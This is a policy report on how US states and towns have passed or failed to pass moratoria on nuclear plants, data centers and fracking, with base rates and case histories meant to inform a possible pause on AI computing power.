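# Why Past Moratoria on Building New Technologies Passed or Failed, and What They Suggest for a Pause on AI Computing Power

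## What is a construction moratorium, and who can impose one?

A construction moratorium is a legal halt on permits or construction for one kind of facility, either for a set time or until some condition is met. American states and towns have tried to impose them on nuclear power plants, gas wells, hog farms, wind turbines and, most recently, data centers, the buildings that hold the computers behind the internet and artificial intelligence. The practice took hold among states in the 1970s. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *What is a Nuclear Power Plant Construction Moratorium?* lists Rhode Island (1974) and California (1976) among the first states to restrict new reactors. Some people who worry about the speed of AI development now want a halt on the computing power it uses. The closest precedents are the moratoria that states have passed or tried and failed to pass.

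Land-use lawyers define a moratorium narrowly. In *Moratorium Nation* (2026), Michael Bommarito, a legal researcher who collected local moratoria from across the country, defines one as a temporary prohibition that keeps things as they are while a government studies a problem or writes new rules. He argues that without the time limit or the planning, it is a permanent ban or an indefinite delay. The Department of Energy's *What Is a Nuclear Moratorium?* (2024) uses the term more loosely, for any state ban or restriction on nuclear energy, with or without an end date. Many of the older cases fit only the looser definition, and they vary considerably.

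### The forms a moratorium takes

The strictest form is an outright ban. Minnesota law forbids the state's utility commission to issue the certificate that a new nuclear plant needs. *State Laws Limiting the Construction of New Nuclear Power Plants* (Lovell, 2006), a survey for a Wisconsin legislative committee, found no other state with an outright ban.

A sunset moratorium ends on a fixed date unless someone renews it. In February 2026, Eagan, Minnesota, adopted a one-year moratorium of this kind on data centers to give the city time to assess its regulations. Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* includes it as an example.

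A conditional moratorium lasts until a specified condition is met. Until Wisconsin repealed its law in 2016, the state's utility regulator could approve a nuclear plant only after finding that a site existed to take the spent fuel from every reactor in the state and that the plant made economic sense for ratepayers. Lovell counted 11 states with conditions about spent fuel, some stricter than others. California, Connecticut, Illinois and Kentucky required only that the federal government had approved a disposal technology. West Virginia required a disposal site that had been working for 24 months. The United States still has no permanent repository for this waste, so the pause became a ban of unknown length.

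Under an approval requirement, a facility may go ahead only after a vote of the legislature or the public. Lovell found at least nine states with such a rule for nuclear plants. Voters decided in Massachusetts, Maine, Montana and Oregon, while the legislature decided in California, Hawaii, Illinois, Rhode Island and Vermont. The details of a rule can reverse its effect. In California, for example, the regulator could proceed unless legislators objected within 100 days.

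The last form is the de facto moratorium, which no law calls a moratorium. Officials may leave permit applications undecided, or a rule may set a requirement that no builder can meet. New Jersey's coastal permitting law required a federally approved method of dealing with radioactive waste, which in practice ruled out new reactors. Nuclear News' *Gov. Sherrill, PSEG CEO talk N.J. nuclear expansion* (2026) calls this a de facto moratorium. It lasted until the governor signed a replacement law in April 2026.

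These categories overlap. New Jersey's rule could also count as a conditional moratorium, and Lovell grouped it with the other waste conditions. Massachusetts combined a list of conditions with a statewide vote. New York's 2026 pause on large data centers is also hard to classify. The governor's press release announced a halt of up to one year, which would make it a sunset moratorium. But Phillips Lytle's *New York State Issues Data Center Moratorium* (2026) notes that the order itself sets no deadline for the study that has to finish before permits resume, so under the legal text the moratorium is conditional.

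### The path of a state bill

Most proposals for a statewide moratorium start as ordinary bills. *At least half of legislatures set to have veto proof majorities*, from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), describes the usual route. A legislator introduces the bill, committees consider it, both chambers vote on it, and the governor signs or vetoes it. The legislature can try to override a veto. Each stage has a veto point, a person or body whose refusal is enough to stop the proposal.

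Opponents can stop a proposal by blocking it at any one veto point, so a proposal with decent odds at each point can still have poor odds overall. Suppose a bill had a 70 percent chance in committee, in each chamber and with the governor. If those chances were independent, it would become law only about 24 percent of the time (0.7⁴). The true figure would be higher, because a bill that is popular in one chamber tends to be popular in the other.

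A legislature can also refuse a moratorium without a vote, because a committee chair can leave the bill off the agenda until the session ends. Of the 14 statewide data center moratorium bills in the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026), 12 had got no further than "introduced" by June 8, 2026.

Maine's bill got much further. In April 2026 the legislature passed LD 307, which would have frozen state and municipal permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 1, 2027. The sponsor, Melanie Sachs, wanted to give officials time to work out rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Lawmakers Pass First-in-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill. In her veto message (Office of the Governor of Maine, 2026), she called a moratorium "appropriate" and objected only that the bill made no exception for one project in the town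 of Jay. The House then voted 72 to 65 in favor of an override, as Budion (2026) reported in *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills' veto*. That was about 53 percent of those voting, short of the two-thirds Maine requires, so the bill failed.

Maine is one of 37 states that require a two-thirds vote to override a governor's veto, according to MultiState's *2026 Legislative Session Dates* (2026). Seven states require three-fifths and six require a simple majority. Only nine states overrode a veto on any subject in the 2026 session, so in most states a governor's veto is likely to be final.

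### Routes around the legislature

A governor can sometimes impose a moratorium alone. On July 14, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that stopped the state environment department from issuing discretionary permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) describes it as the first statewide moratorium of its kind. An executive order is quick and involves one veto point instead of four or five, but it binds only the agencies that the governor directs, and a later governor can withdraw it.

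Agencies and grid operators can also stop construction. *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), an alert to developers from the law firm McGuireWoods, reports that Texas halted new data center connections to the electricity grid pending an audit involving ERCOT, which operates most of the state's grid. A developer affected by the halt may have every building permit but still lack electricity, unless it can generate its own.

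Some states also let citizens put laws to a statewide vote. In an initiative, supporters collect signatures to put a new statute or constitutional amendment on the ballot. In a veto referendum, they collect signatures to ask voters whether to keep a law the legislature has already passed. According to Ballotpedia's *What states allow citizens to initiate ballot measures* (2024), 24 states offer neither process statewide. An initiative doesn't need approval from a committee, either chamber or the governor, but collecting enough signatures can be difficult. In Ohio, the group Conserve Ohio proposed a constitutional amendment to prohibit data centers with a peak load above 25 megawatts. The group needed about 413,000 valid signatures for the November 2026 ballot and fell short, according to The Vindicator's *Voter issue on banning data centers in Ohio falls short of signatures* (2026). The organizers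 now hope to get the amendment on the ballot in 2027, according to the News and Sentinel's *Ohio proposed constitutional amendment to ban data centers* (2026).

Local governments impose by far the most moratoria. Bommarito identified at least 222 communities in 30 states that had paused data centers, solar farms, wind turbines or battery storage by April 2026. The pauses run from 60 days in Ypsilanti, Michigan, to nearly three years in Harvey County, Kansas, and the median in Bommarito's data is 365 days.

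Whether a town may impose a moratorium depends on the authority its state has given it. That authority comes from the police power, the general power to make rules protecting public health, safety and welfare. States hold it in their own right. The federal government has no general police power and must rely on a specific power in the Constitution, such as the power to regulate interstate commerce. Towns and counties have only what their state grants them, and states do this in two main ways. Under Dillon's Rule, a local government may do only what the state has expressly or by clear implication allowed, and any reasonable doubt counts against it. Under home rule, a local government may act unless the state has forbidden it. Bommarito estimates that about 31 states apply some form of Dillon's Rule, though many are hybrids. In Michigan, for example, cities have home rule but townships do not.

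Virginia follows Dillon's Rule strictly, and its supreme court held in 1975 that the zoning laws gave Fairfax County no power to freeze development applications. Loudoun County, the largest data center market in the world, concluded that it could not lawfully impose a blanket moratorium. It instead changed its zoning to require special approval for each new data center, which was a slower process. Even under home rule, a state can always take the power back through preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides a lower one. West Virginia used preemption in 2025 to bar its counties and cities from regulating data centers. Courts also limit moratoria, mainly those that are prolonged without any planning.

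### Data centers and the megawatt threshold

A data center is a building full of computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. The largest are called hyperscale data centers. The Rockefeller Institute uses a cut-off of 5,000 servers, but lawmakers who set a size limit usually base it on electrical power, because regulators can check a power connection more easily than they can count servers.

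A megawatt is one million watts and measures the rate at which a facility uses electricity at a given moment. A 50-megawatt data center typically covers at least 150,000 square feet, according to Cuddy & Feder's *New York's First in Nation Statewide Large Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Data centers used 183 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, according to a Pew figure cited in the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers* (2026). That averages about 21,000 megawatts over the year, equal to about 420 data centers each drawing a constant 50 megawatts.

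A moratorium's megawatt threshold determines which projects it covers. Among the 14 bills on the Rockefeller Institute's list, Virginia's started at 1 megawatt, South Carolina's at 5 and South Dakota's at 50, while Minnesota, Oklahoma, Vermont and Wisconsin all chose 100. Four named no size. A 1-megawatt threshold covers fairly modest server buildings, while a 100-megawatt threshold exempts most ordinary ones. A threshold also gives developers a reason to split a large project into several small ones. New York's order prevents the simplest version of this by treating facilities on adjoining sites as one data center, and it counts both the power a site uses and the power it could use.

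AI depends on these buildings because its chips need more power and cooling than an ordinary office building can supply. Developers train a large AI model by running thousands of specialized chips together for weeks or months, and they need more chips afterwards to answer users' requests. The chips have to sit close together with fast connections between them. They draw power day and night, and nearly all of it turns into heat that the building has to remove. A state that stops new data centers therefore limits where new AI chips can go, though chips already in place keep running and developers can build in another state. The moratorium also affects services other than AI, since data centers handle e-mail, video and bank records too.

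### Base rates, and why the form comes first

A base rate is the share of comparable past cases in which some outcome occurred. A forecaster can start from it and then adjust for what is special about a new case. For example, Ballotpedia's *Legislatures considered 334 proposals related to initiative, referendum, and recall in 2024* reports that state legislatures passed 40 of the 334 proposals, or 12 percent, close to the longer-run average of 11.39 percent a year. Someone who knew nothing else about a new bill on the subject could reasonably start by giving it about a one in nine chance of passing.

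The hardest part of estimating how often moratoria pass is deciding which cases are comparable. State legislators filed around 200 data center bills of all kinds in 2026, and 38 of them had contributed to new laws when ION Analytics published *Data center moratorium threats, incentive pullbacks, energy costs dominate YTD26 state-level legislative* (2026). That is roughly one in five, about the same as the 2025 rate that McGuireWoods' figures imply. But none of the 14 statewide moratorium bills on the Rockefeller Institute's list had become law by June 8, so the one-in-five rate would be a badly misleading forecast for a moratorium. The result also depends on whether the count is of states or bills. New York's executive order counts as a success in a tally of states that imposed a pause, but it doesn't appear in a tally of bills passed.

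The number of nuclear moratoria depends on which kinds of restriction are counted. The Department of Energy counted 16 states that had restricted reactors since the 1970s. By September 2024, four had repealed their restrictions, nine still had statewide ones, and New York, Connecticut and Illinois had partial limits, such as Illinois's cap of 300 megawatts on a new reactor. The share still in force was therefore 56 percent, or 75 percent if partial limits count. Three of the nine statewide "moratoriums", in Hawaii, Rhode Island and Vermont, were approval requirements, which a legislature could satisfy with one favorable vote. These differ too much from Minnesota's ban, or from a town's one-year pause that expires by itself, for an average across them to be meaningful.

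## Why did some states restrict new nuclear plants?

Sixteen states have restricted new nuclear plants since the 1970s, by the Department of Energy's count. Legislatures passed twelve of the restrictions, voters passed three by initiative, and Hawaii put its rule in the state constitution. The most common reason was spent fuel, the highly radioactive material every reactor leaves behind. Many early campaigners also wanted legislators or voters, rather than federal regulators and utilities, to decide whether to build a plant.

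### The sixteen states

| State | Year | Form | Route | Condition or stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island | 1974 | Approval by legislature | Statute | None stated; also covers oil refineries |
| Vermont | 1975 | Approval by legislature | Statute | Plant must promote the general welfare |
| California | 1976 | Conditional | Statute | Approved technology for reprocessing and disposing of spent fuel |
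| Hawaii | 1978 | Approval by two-thirds of each house | Constitution | None stated |
| Montana | 1978 | Conditional, plus approval by voters | Initiative | Waste, safety, accident compensation, rising costs |
| Oregon | 1980 | Conditional, plus approval by voters | Initiative | Licensed waste repository |
| Massachusetts | 1982 | Conditional, plus approval by voters | Initiative | Waste, emergency planning, decommissioning, energy needs |
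| Wisconsin | Probably early 1980s | Conditional | Statute | Waste site; benefit to ratepayers |
| Illinois | 1987 | Conditional, unless legislature approves the plant | Statute | Approved disposal technology |
| Minnesota | 1994 | Ban | Statute | None in the text |
| West Virginia | About 1996 | Conditional | Statute | Working waste site; cost to ratepayers; environmental rules |
| Connecticut | By 2006 | Conditional | Statute | Approved disposal technology |
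| Kentucky | By 2006 | Conditional | Statute | Approved disposal technology |
| Maine | By 2006 | Conditional, plus approval by voters | Statute | Working waste site |
| New Jersey | By 2006 | Conditional (de facto moratorium) | Statute | Safe, federally approved waste disposal |
| New York | No firm date | Ban on Long Island only | Statute | None in the text |

Information on the laws' forms and conditions comes mainly from Lovell's survey. The survey doesn't give adoption years, so for Connecticut, Kentucky, Maine and New Jersey it shows only that the laws existed by 2006.

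Some published counts of states that have had moratoria give 14 and others 16, probably because only the higher counts include Connecticut and New York. *Nuclear Moratoriums 101*, a guide from the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, lists eight states with moratoria and six that have repealed theirs, for a total of 14. It lists Connecticut and New York separately, as having partial restrictions. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance also counts 14, probably leaving out the same two states, but it names only some of the states it counted.

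Both states are reasonable to leave out. Connecticut now allows new reactors at its one operating nuclear site. New York's ban covers only Long Island and part of Queens, and the passage of the statute quoted in Brilliant Maps' *9 States Currently Ban All New Nuclear Power Stations In Their State* (2024) bars only the Long Island Power Authority, a public utility, from building or running a reactor there.

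Lower totals usually count only the laws still in force. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Bans Tumble as Once-Skeptical States Seek Carbon Cuts* (2021) gives 13, which matches the Department of Energy's 16 minus the three that had repealed their laws by then. *State and Local Permitting Restrictions on Nuclear Power*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, after West Virginia had also repealed its law, lists 12.

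A looser definition would add states such as Pennsylvania and Kansas. Pennsylvania allowed a nuclear plant only if a comparable coal plant was impossible to site or would cost ratepayers more. Kansas presumed that a utility was imprudent if it built surplus nuclear capacity before there was an approved method of waste disposal, and the utility then couldn't charge customers for that capacity. This made reactors harder to finance but didn't ban them. Lovell describes both laws, but neither state is among the Department of Energy's 16.

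### California and Proposition 15

California's restriction came out of a fight over a much harsher proposal, Proposition 15, which went to voters on June 8, 1976. It was the first in a series of statewide initiatives on nuclear power. The state had three nuclear plants in operation, four under construction and 24 more planned, according to the Ann Arbor Sun's *Special Report* (1976).

Environmental Law Reporter's *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976) describes the two conditions in Proposition 15. The first required full compensation for victims of a nuclear accident. A federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, capped the industry's liability at $560 million per accident. If the cap still applied after a year, existing plants would have to cut their output to 60 percent of capacity.

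The second condition required two-thirds of each house of the legislature to find that full-scale tests had shown reactor safety systems to be effective, and that plants could store their waste with no reasonable chance of a leak. After three years without a favorable preliminary finding, nobody could build a new plant, and after five years without a final one, existing plants would have to cut their output by a further 10 percent a year. If the state enforced every provision, construction starts would end in June 1979 and the last reactor would close by June 1987.

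Opponents of Proposition 15 called it a disguised ban, which was closer to its likely effect than supporters' description of it as a safety law. Congress had voted overwhelmingly in December 1975 to extend the liability cap, so California had little hope of meeting the first condition. Under the two-thirds rule, 14 members of the 40-seat state senate could also block a favorable finding.

Supporters of the restrictions mainly argued that elected officials should decide how much risk the public had to bear, because nuclear experts disagreed about the risks. They also asked why the industry needed a cap on its liability if a serious accident was as unlikely as it claimed. Opponents replied that federal regulators already protected the public and that nuclear safety was too technical for voters or legislators to judge. They also warned of lost jobs and higher electricity bills.

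Environmental and community groups ran the campaign for the measure, which the consumer advocate Ralph Nader also supported. Utilities such as Pacific Gas and Electric, the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse and the engineering firm Bechtel paid for most of the campaign against it. Nader's *A Down-Home Review of Power* listed General Motors and General Electric among the companies paying to defeat it. Companies in other states contributed too, hoping that defeating the measure in California would discourage similar initiatives elsewhere. The Ann Arbor Sun's *Nuclear Power* (1976) reported that a professional campaign firm had set up the opposition group, Citizens for Jobs and Energy, for a $35,000 fee.

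Scientists and unions did not all take the same side. According to *Nuclear Power Plants*, a record of the measure in a California law school's archive, the chemist Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate, signed the official ballot argument in favor, along with the presidents of the Sierra Club and a local branch of the electrical workers' union. The physicist Robert Hofstadter, also a Nobel laureate, signed the official argument against.

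The opponents had far more money. By early May they had raised $1.5 million, against about $450,000 for the supporters, most of whose donations were under $100. In April the California Supreme Court had struck down the state's limits on campaign spending, and Environmental Law Reporter puts the final totals at $7 million for the opponents and $1 million for the supporters. The Ann Arbor Sun reported that many observers had expected a close race until the court's decision, and afterwards expected the measure to lose by about 60 to 40.

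The federal government also helped the initiative's opponents. GAO's *Federal Attempts to Influence the Outcome of the June 1976 California Nuclear* (1978), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the federal energy research agency had stepped up its exhibits, publications and speeches in California before the vote. Senior officials wanted to present nuclear power favorably and avoided discussing its drawbacks objectively. The auditors concluded that this was legal because no federal statute prohibited agencies from trying to influence a state referendum.

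On June 2, six days before the vote, the legislature enacted three milder bills. Two barred new plants until the federal government had approved technologies for reprocessing spent fuel and for disposing of high-level waste. The third ordered a study of building reactors underground. Unlike Proposition 15, the bills exempted plants already running or largely built, and they gave legislators 100 days to object instead of requiring a two-thirds vote.

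Voters rejected Proposition 15 by 67.5 percent to 32.5 percent, but California still got a moratorium on new plants. Environmental Law Reporter noted at the time that the milder laws could achieve one of the main goals of the initiative's supporters because reprocessing was many years from operation. Fifty years later, California still has no approved way for new plants to bypass the waste condition.

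Proposition 15's defeat has several plausible explanations. Environmental Law Reporter suggested that the legislature's bills had persuaded undecided voters that the initiative was premature. *California's Proposition 15*, an analysis by the utility Pacific Gas and Electric, concluded that voters had found the measure too drastic. It also credited the "no" campaign's focus on costs and jobs, and called the "yes" campaign badly managed and inconsistent. The company had an interest in presenting the result as a considered judgment by voters.

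Survey evidence suggests that many voters did not have firm views. In *Science policy by referendum*, Hensler and Hensler (1981) found that most of the Californians they surveyed knew very little about nuclear plants. People's knowledge was almost unrelated to whether they favored nuclear power, and opposition to it was not part of a wider ideology. A campaign could probably sway such voters more easily than those with settled opinions, though the survey does not establish that the opponents' advertising swayed them.

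### The other ballot measures

Six more states voted on nuclear initiatives in November 1976, and all six rejected them. In total, about 2.7 million people (33 percent) voted in favor and 5.4 million against, almost the same split as in California.

| Measure | Date | Who would have the final say | Yes vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Proposition 15 | June 1976 | Legislature | 32.5% |
| Arizona Proposition 200 | November 1976 | Legislature | 29.9% |
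| Colorado Amendment 3 | November 1976 | Legislature | 29.3% |
| Ohio constitutional amendment | November 1976 | Legislature | 31.8% |
| Washington Initiative 325 | November 1976 | Legislature | 33.4% |
| Montana I-71 | November 1976 | Legislature | 40.7% |
| Oregon Measure 9 | November 1976 | Legislature | 42.0% |
| Montana I-80 | November 1978 | Voters | 65.1% |
| Oregon Measure 7 | November 1980 | Voters | 53.2% |

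The Arizona and Colorado results come from Ballotpedia's *1976 ballot measures*, and both Montana results come from the Montana Secretary of State's *1906-Current Historical Ballot Initiatives and Referenda*.

The November results cast doubt on some of the explanations for the defeat of California's Proposition 15. The California legislature's rival bills can hardly explain why measures failed by similar margins in Ohio and Arizona. The threat to existing plants doesn't explain much either, because the Colorado and Oregon initiatives were nearly identical to Proposition 15 but exempted existing plants, and Colorado's still did worse.

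All seven initiatives that lost in 1976 would also have given the legislature the final say on nuclear plants. Oregon's closely copied Proposition 15, requiring removal of the liability cap and a two-thirds vote in each house (Ballotpedia, *Oregon Measure 9, Regulation of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Initiative (1976)*). Washington's also required a two-thirds vote of the legislature (Ballotpedia, *Washington Initiative 325, Two-Thirds Vote for New Nuclear Power Facilities Measure (1976)*). Ohio's combined legislative approval with strict liability for any injury a plant caused (Ballotpedia, *Ohio Legislative Approval, Hearings, and Liability for Nuclear Power Plants Initiative (1976)*).

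Montana offers the best comparison because its voters considered both approaches within two years. In 1976 they rejected I-71, which required the legislature to approve any new nuclear facility, by 175,925 votes to 120,557. In 1978 they passed I-80, which gave that decision to voters, by 177,778 to 95,179. The "yes" share was 24 percentage points higher for I-80 than for I-71. In the Flathead Beacon (2021), a supporter of I-80 recalled that many people had thought the public should have "the final yes or no vote."

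I-80 passed even though its conditions were strict. Much like Proposition 15, it required full compensation for accidents, proof that safety systems worked and proof that waste could not escape. It also required developers to post a bond of at least 30 percent of a plant's capital cost to pay for dismantling it. So voters will accept strict conditions, at least in a state with no nuclear plants to lose. The change in who had the final say is the most likely reason for the different result, though other things could have changed between the two elections.

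Oregon also changed its approach. Ballotpedia's *Oregon Measure 7, Voter Approval for Nuclear Waste Facilities Initiative (1980)* describes a simpler proposal than the one that failed in 1976. A new plant would need a licensed permanent site for its waste and approval in a statewide vote. The measure did not mention the liability cap or a two-thirds vote of the legislature, and it passed with 53.2 percent of the vote.

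Massachusetts voters approved a similar combination in 1982, according to Ballotpedia's *Nuclear energy ballot measures*. Hawaii is the main exception, because its voters agreed in 1978 to leave the decision to the legislature.

Voters were much less willing to close running plants than to restrict new ones. Maine voters rejected proposals to prohibit nuclear power in both 1980 and 1982. Massachusetts voters rejected a prohibition in 1988, six years after the state restricted new plants. Oregon voters rejected four measures between 1986 and 1992 to stop or restrict nuclear operations, most of which named Trojan, the state's only nuclear power plant.

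### Did Three Mile Island cause the wave?

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partially melted down. The Nuclear Energy Institute says the resulting loss of public confidence was one of the main catalysts for the moratoria, and that support for nuclear energy fell by nearly 23 percent.

The adoption dates do not fit that account well. Rhode Island, Vermont, California, Hawaii and Montana all acted before the Three Mile Island accident. Oregon, Massachusetts, Illinois, Minnesota and West Virginia acted after it. Wisconsin probably did too, because the Department of Energy says the state's law was more than three decades old when it was repealed in 2016. The other five states have no firm date. So between five and ten of the 16 restrictions came before the accident.

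The accident therefore did not prompt the first restrictions, and it is doubtful that it influenced the latest ones. Illinois passed its law eight years after the accident, Minnesota 15 years after and West Virginia about 17. By then, the 1986 Chernobyl disaster in the Soviet Union was a more recent memory.

Ballot results provide only slightly more evidence that the 1979 Three Mile Island accident led states to restrict new plants. Voters approved two of the nine proposals to restrict new reactors in 1976 and 1978, and two of the five in 1980 and 1982. The approval rate rose from 22 percent to 40 percent, but it would have fallen to 20 percent if one of the two later approvals had failed. Support for restrictions in Oregon rose by 11 points between 1976 and 1980, but support in Montana had risen by more than twice as much before the accident.

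The Three Mile Island accident may have helped get proposals onto the ballot more than it helped them pass. Opponents of nuclear power in Maine qualified their first initiative for the ballot in December 1979, nine months after the accident, with 55,834 signatures, according to Ballotpedia's *Maine Prohibit Nuclear Fission for Electricity Measure (September 1980)*. Voters rejected it in September 1980, and Missouri voters rejected a proposed prohibition that November.

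In 1980, a Montana initiative to ban radioactive waste disposal in the state passed by only 416 votes after a recount. That was much closer than the vote on I-80 two years earlier. The two measures dealt with different issues, but the result does not suggest that the accident had produced a large anti-nuclear majority.

The content of the laws is also evidence that the Three Mile Island accident didn't prompt them. Most of them set conditions about spent fuel, while the accident was a failure of reactor cooling. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance names the lack of a federal waste repository as a primary driver, and lists safety, costs and public opposition as other reasons.

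A law's wording is weak evidence of what its supporters cared about. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that only the federal government could regulate radiation from nuclear plants, so legislators worried about a meltdown had good legal reasons to write about waste or cost instead. California's laws did not mention reactor safety, and the Supreme Court upheld the state's waste condition in 1983. Fear of accidents may have mattered more than the statutes suggest, both before and after 1979.

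### Minnesota and Prairie Island

Minnesota's ban grew out of a dispute about waste at an existing plant. The owner of the Prairie Island nuclear plant was running out of room for spent fuel and needed the state's permission to store more on the site. In 1994 the legislature passed a law that allowed more storage and banned new nuclear plants. The compromise kept the plant running and gave its opponents an assurance that the state would not add reactors that produced more waste.

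The statute still deals with both subjects together. If a plant needs more storage to extend its license, the clause after the ban requires the application to address the effects of the extra years of operation.

Minnesota's ban on new nuclear plants would remain in force until the legislature repealed it, even if a permanent federal waste site opened. The Nuclear Energy Institute describes the law as a moratorium that depends on such a site, but the text contains no such condition.

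### Rising costs and falling orders

Cost was a motive from early on. The law that Montana voters passed in 1978 lists among its concerns "the spending of scarce capital to pay the rapidly increasing costs of nuclear facilities" (Montana Legislature, *Montana Code Annotated*, 1999). The economic tests in Wisconsin's and West Virginia's laws mattered because regulated utilities normally recover construction costs through customers' bills. Households could therefore end up paying for a reactor that ran far over budget.

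By the late 1970s, the financial risk of new reactors was a realistic worry. The Nuclear Energy Institute says that projects faced cost overruns, delays and cancellations, and that moratoria helped states limit their financial risk. Consumer advocates could therefore oppose new reactors even if they had no strong view about radiation.

Rising costs also weakened the case against a moratorium. A ban gives up the value of whatever people would have built without it. In 1976, opponents of California's Proposition 15 could point to three operating plants, four under construction and many more planned, and they estimated that a shutdown would cost $2 billion. The legislature's version exempted the existing projects, so it put much less at risk. As utilities canceled reactors, the planned ones became less valuable too. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades after 1978,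 so a state that restricted them in the 1980s or 1990s gave up very little in the short run.

Some states had almost nothing to lose by restricting new nuclear plants. Hawaii and Rhode Island had never had a commercial nuclear plant, and R Street Institute's figures show no nuclear generation in either state between 2001 and 2023. West Virginia had no nuclear plants either, and coal dominated its economy. Environmental Law Reporter observed in 1976 that few jobs in Oregon depended on nuclear power, and the initiative there came closer to passing than any other that year.

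The decline in orders for new plants better explains why later restrictions met little resistance than why the first states wanted them, because falling orders also reduced the need for a ban. R Street Institute argues that legislatures seldom restrict an energy source that nobody is likely to build in their state, and that restrictions on wind and solar power have spread as construction has increased. The early nuclear laws fit this pattern. Rhode Island, Vermont and California restricted new plants while the industry still planned to expand, with about 200 more plants expected nationwide by 2000.

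## Why did a few states stop fracking while most allowed it?

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, means pumping water, sand and chemicals down a well at high pressure to crack the rock and release oil or gas. Companies combined it with wells that turn sideways and run through a rock layer for thousands of feet, which opened up shale formations they had found too costly to drill.

By 2013, companies were fracking up to 95 percent of new American oil and gas wells. Most states allowed it, but Vermont, New York, Maryland and Washington have banned it, and New Jersey and Oregon stopped it for a time. In California, the state's regulator ended fracking without a new law after several bills had failed.

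Vermont and Washington had no gas to give up when they banned fracking, much as some states that restricted nuclear plants had no prospect of getting one. But a lack of gas doesn't explain the bans in New York and Maryland, which both sit on the Marcellus Shale, the formation that made Pennsylvania a major gas producer.

### New York: from a delayed review to a ban

The Marcellus Shale might hold up to 489 trillion cubic feet of gas across several states, according to *Marcellus Shale*, a web page from New York's environmental regulator, the DEC. New York used about 1.1 trillion cubic feet a year, though nobody knew how much companies could profitably extract from the shale within the state. Drillers had used a smaller-scale form of fracking in New York since at least the 1950s, and the DEC knew of no case of it contaminating groundwater there.

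New York's halt began with an environmental review. The state's regulator relied on a 1992 general impact statement for gas drilling that didn't cover the newer method, high-volume fracking. In 2008 Governor David Paterson, a Democrat, told the regulator to write a supplement, and it withheld permits for high-volume fracking while it did so. This created a de facto moratorium without requiring a vote in the legislature.

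By the summer of 2010 the review looked nearly finished, and permits could have followed soon after. In August the state senate voted 48 to 9 to suspend new fracking permits until May 15, 2011. According to The Catskill Chronicle's *The New York State Senate Passes Gas Drilling Moratorium Bill* (2010), fifteen Republicans voted for the bill, which many people had thought could not pass.

Two events outside the state helped the bill. Its sponsor, Antoine Thompson, said the BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico had sped up its passage, according to ProPublica's *New York Senate passes temporary ban on hydraulic fracturing*. Legislators had also seen spills and water contamination follow Pennsylvania's drilling boom. Another senator, Stewart-Cousins (2010), warned that drilling could contaminate the drinking water of more than 12 million people in the New York City area. So the bill appealed to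 many voters who lived far from any likely well.

The Assembly passed the bill by 93 to 43 in November (Navarro, 2010, *N.Y. Assembly Approves Fracking Moratorium*). That was a large majority, but it fell short of the 100 votes, two-thirds of all Assembly members, needed to override a veto.

Paterson vetoed the bill on December 11. Its wording covered every fracked well, including the conventional vertical wells that the state already allowed. He argued in his veto statement, which the local radio station WGXC published, that the bill would put people out of work for a moratorium that was "principally symbolic." He instead issued an executive order limited to high-volume fracking in horizontal wells.

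Both sides welcomed part of the outcome. The head of the state's oil and gas association said he was "very pleased" with the veto, according to a news report reposted by Toxics Targeting, an environmental data firm. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, celebrated the order in *NY Becomes First State to Impose a Moratorium on Hydraulic Fracturing*.

Paterson's executive order made little immediate difference. The regulator already had about 58 applications pending and did not expect to act on them until it finished its review, according to ProPublica's *Executive order suspending fracking brings little change*. Pete Grannis, whom Paterson had recently fired as head of the regulator, called the order "more of a political cover" than a real change to the regulator's work.

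The halt lasted much longer than Paterson had announced. His office said that high-volume fracking could not start before July 1, 2011, but the order contains no such date and only bars the regulator from issuing permits before the final impact statement. New York's 2026 data center order has the same gap between the announced length and the legal text. Paterson's successor, Andrew Cuomo, also a Democrat, kept the fracking order in force, and the final statement did not appear until May 2015.

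Cuomo had once seemed ready to allow fracking, according to The New York Times' *Citing Health Risks, Cuomo Bans Fracking in New York State* (2014). Supporters promoted it as a way to revive poor communities near the Pennsylvania border, and in 2012 his administration considered allowing it in parts of five counties there. That September he said he would wait for a study by state health officials. They reported in December 2014, a month after his reelection, and he announced a ban.

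### A health review as grounds for a ban

New York's health department recommended a ban because the evidence was too incomplete to show that fracking was safe. It did not claim to have measured how much harm fracking would do in the state. *New York Will Prohibit Hydraulic Fracturing for Shale Gas Development*, a note by the law firm Babst Calland, reports that Howard Zucker, the acting health commissioner, said it would be "reckless" to go ahead before researchers knew more. Scientific American's *Fracking Banned in New York* summed up six years of studies as indicating that companies could frack safely but often did not.

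The decision therefore depended on who had the burden of proof. Large gaps in the research were a reason to refuse permits if drillers had to show that fracking was safe, but a reason to issue them if the state had to show that it was dangerous. Critics of the ban put the burden on the state. An article in The National Law Review complained that the ban relied on "somewhat vague assertions of unquantified public health risk."

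In the same month, however, a Maryland study of the same rock formation found that the state could manage the risks "to an acceptable level" with best practices, monitoring and enforcement, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2017). Maryland later banned fracking anyway, so a ban did not require an official finding of unacceptable risk. New York's finding did give Cuomo a reason to act that did not depend on his own judgment. He had promised to be "bound by what the experts say," according to Transport Topics' *Cuomo to Ban Fracking; Health Officials Call It Unsafe*.

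New York's regulator completed the ban on June 29, 2015, after nearly seven years of review and more than 260,000 public comments, according to Babst Calland's *New York Formally Bans High-Volume Hydraulic Fracturing to Develop Marcellus Shale*. It did so by choosing not to create a permit program and refusing to process individual applications. A later governor's administration could have tried to reopen that decision, but in 2020 the legislature wrote the ban into law as part of the state budget. In 2024 the legislature closed a loophole by also banning fracking that uses carbon dioxide instead of water.

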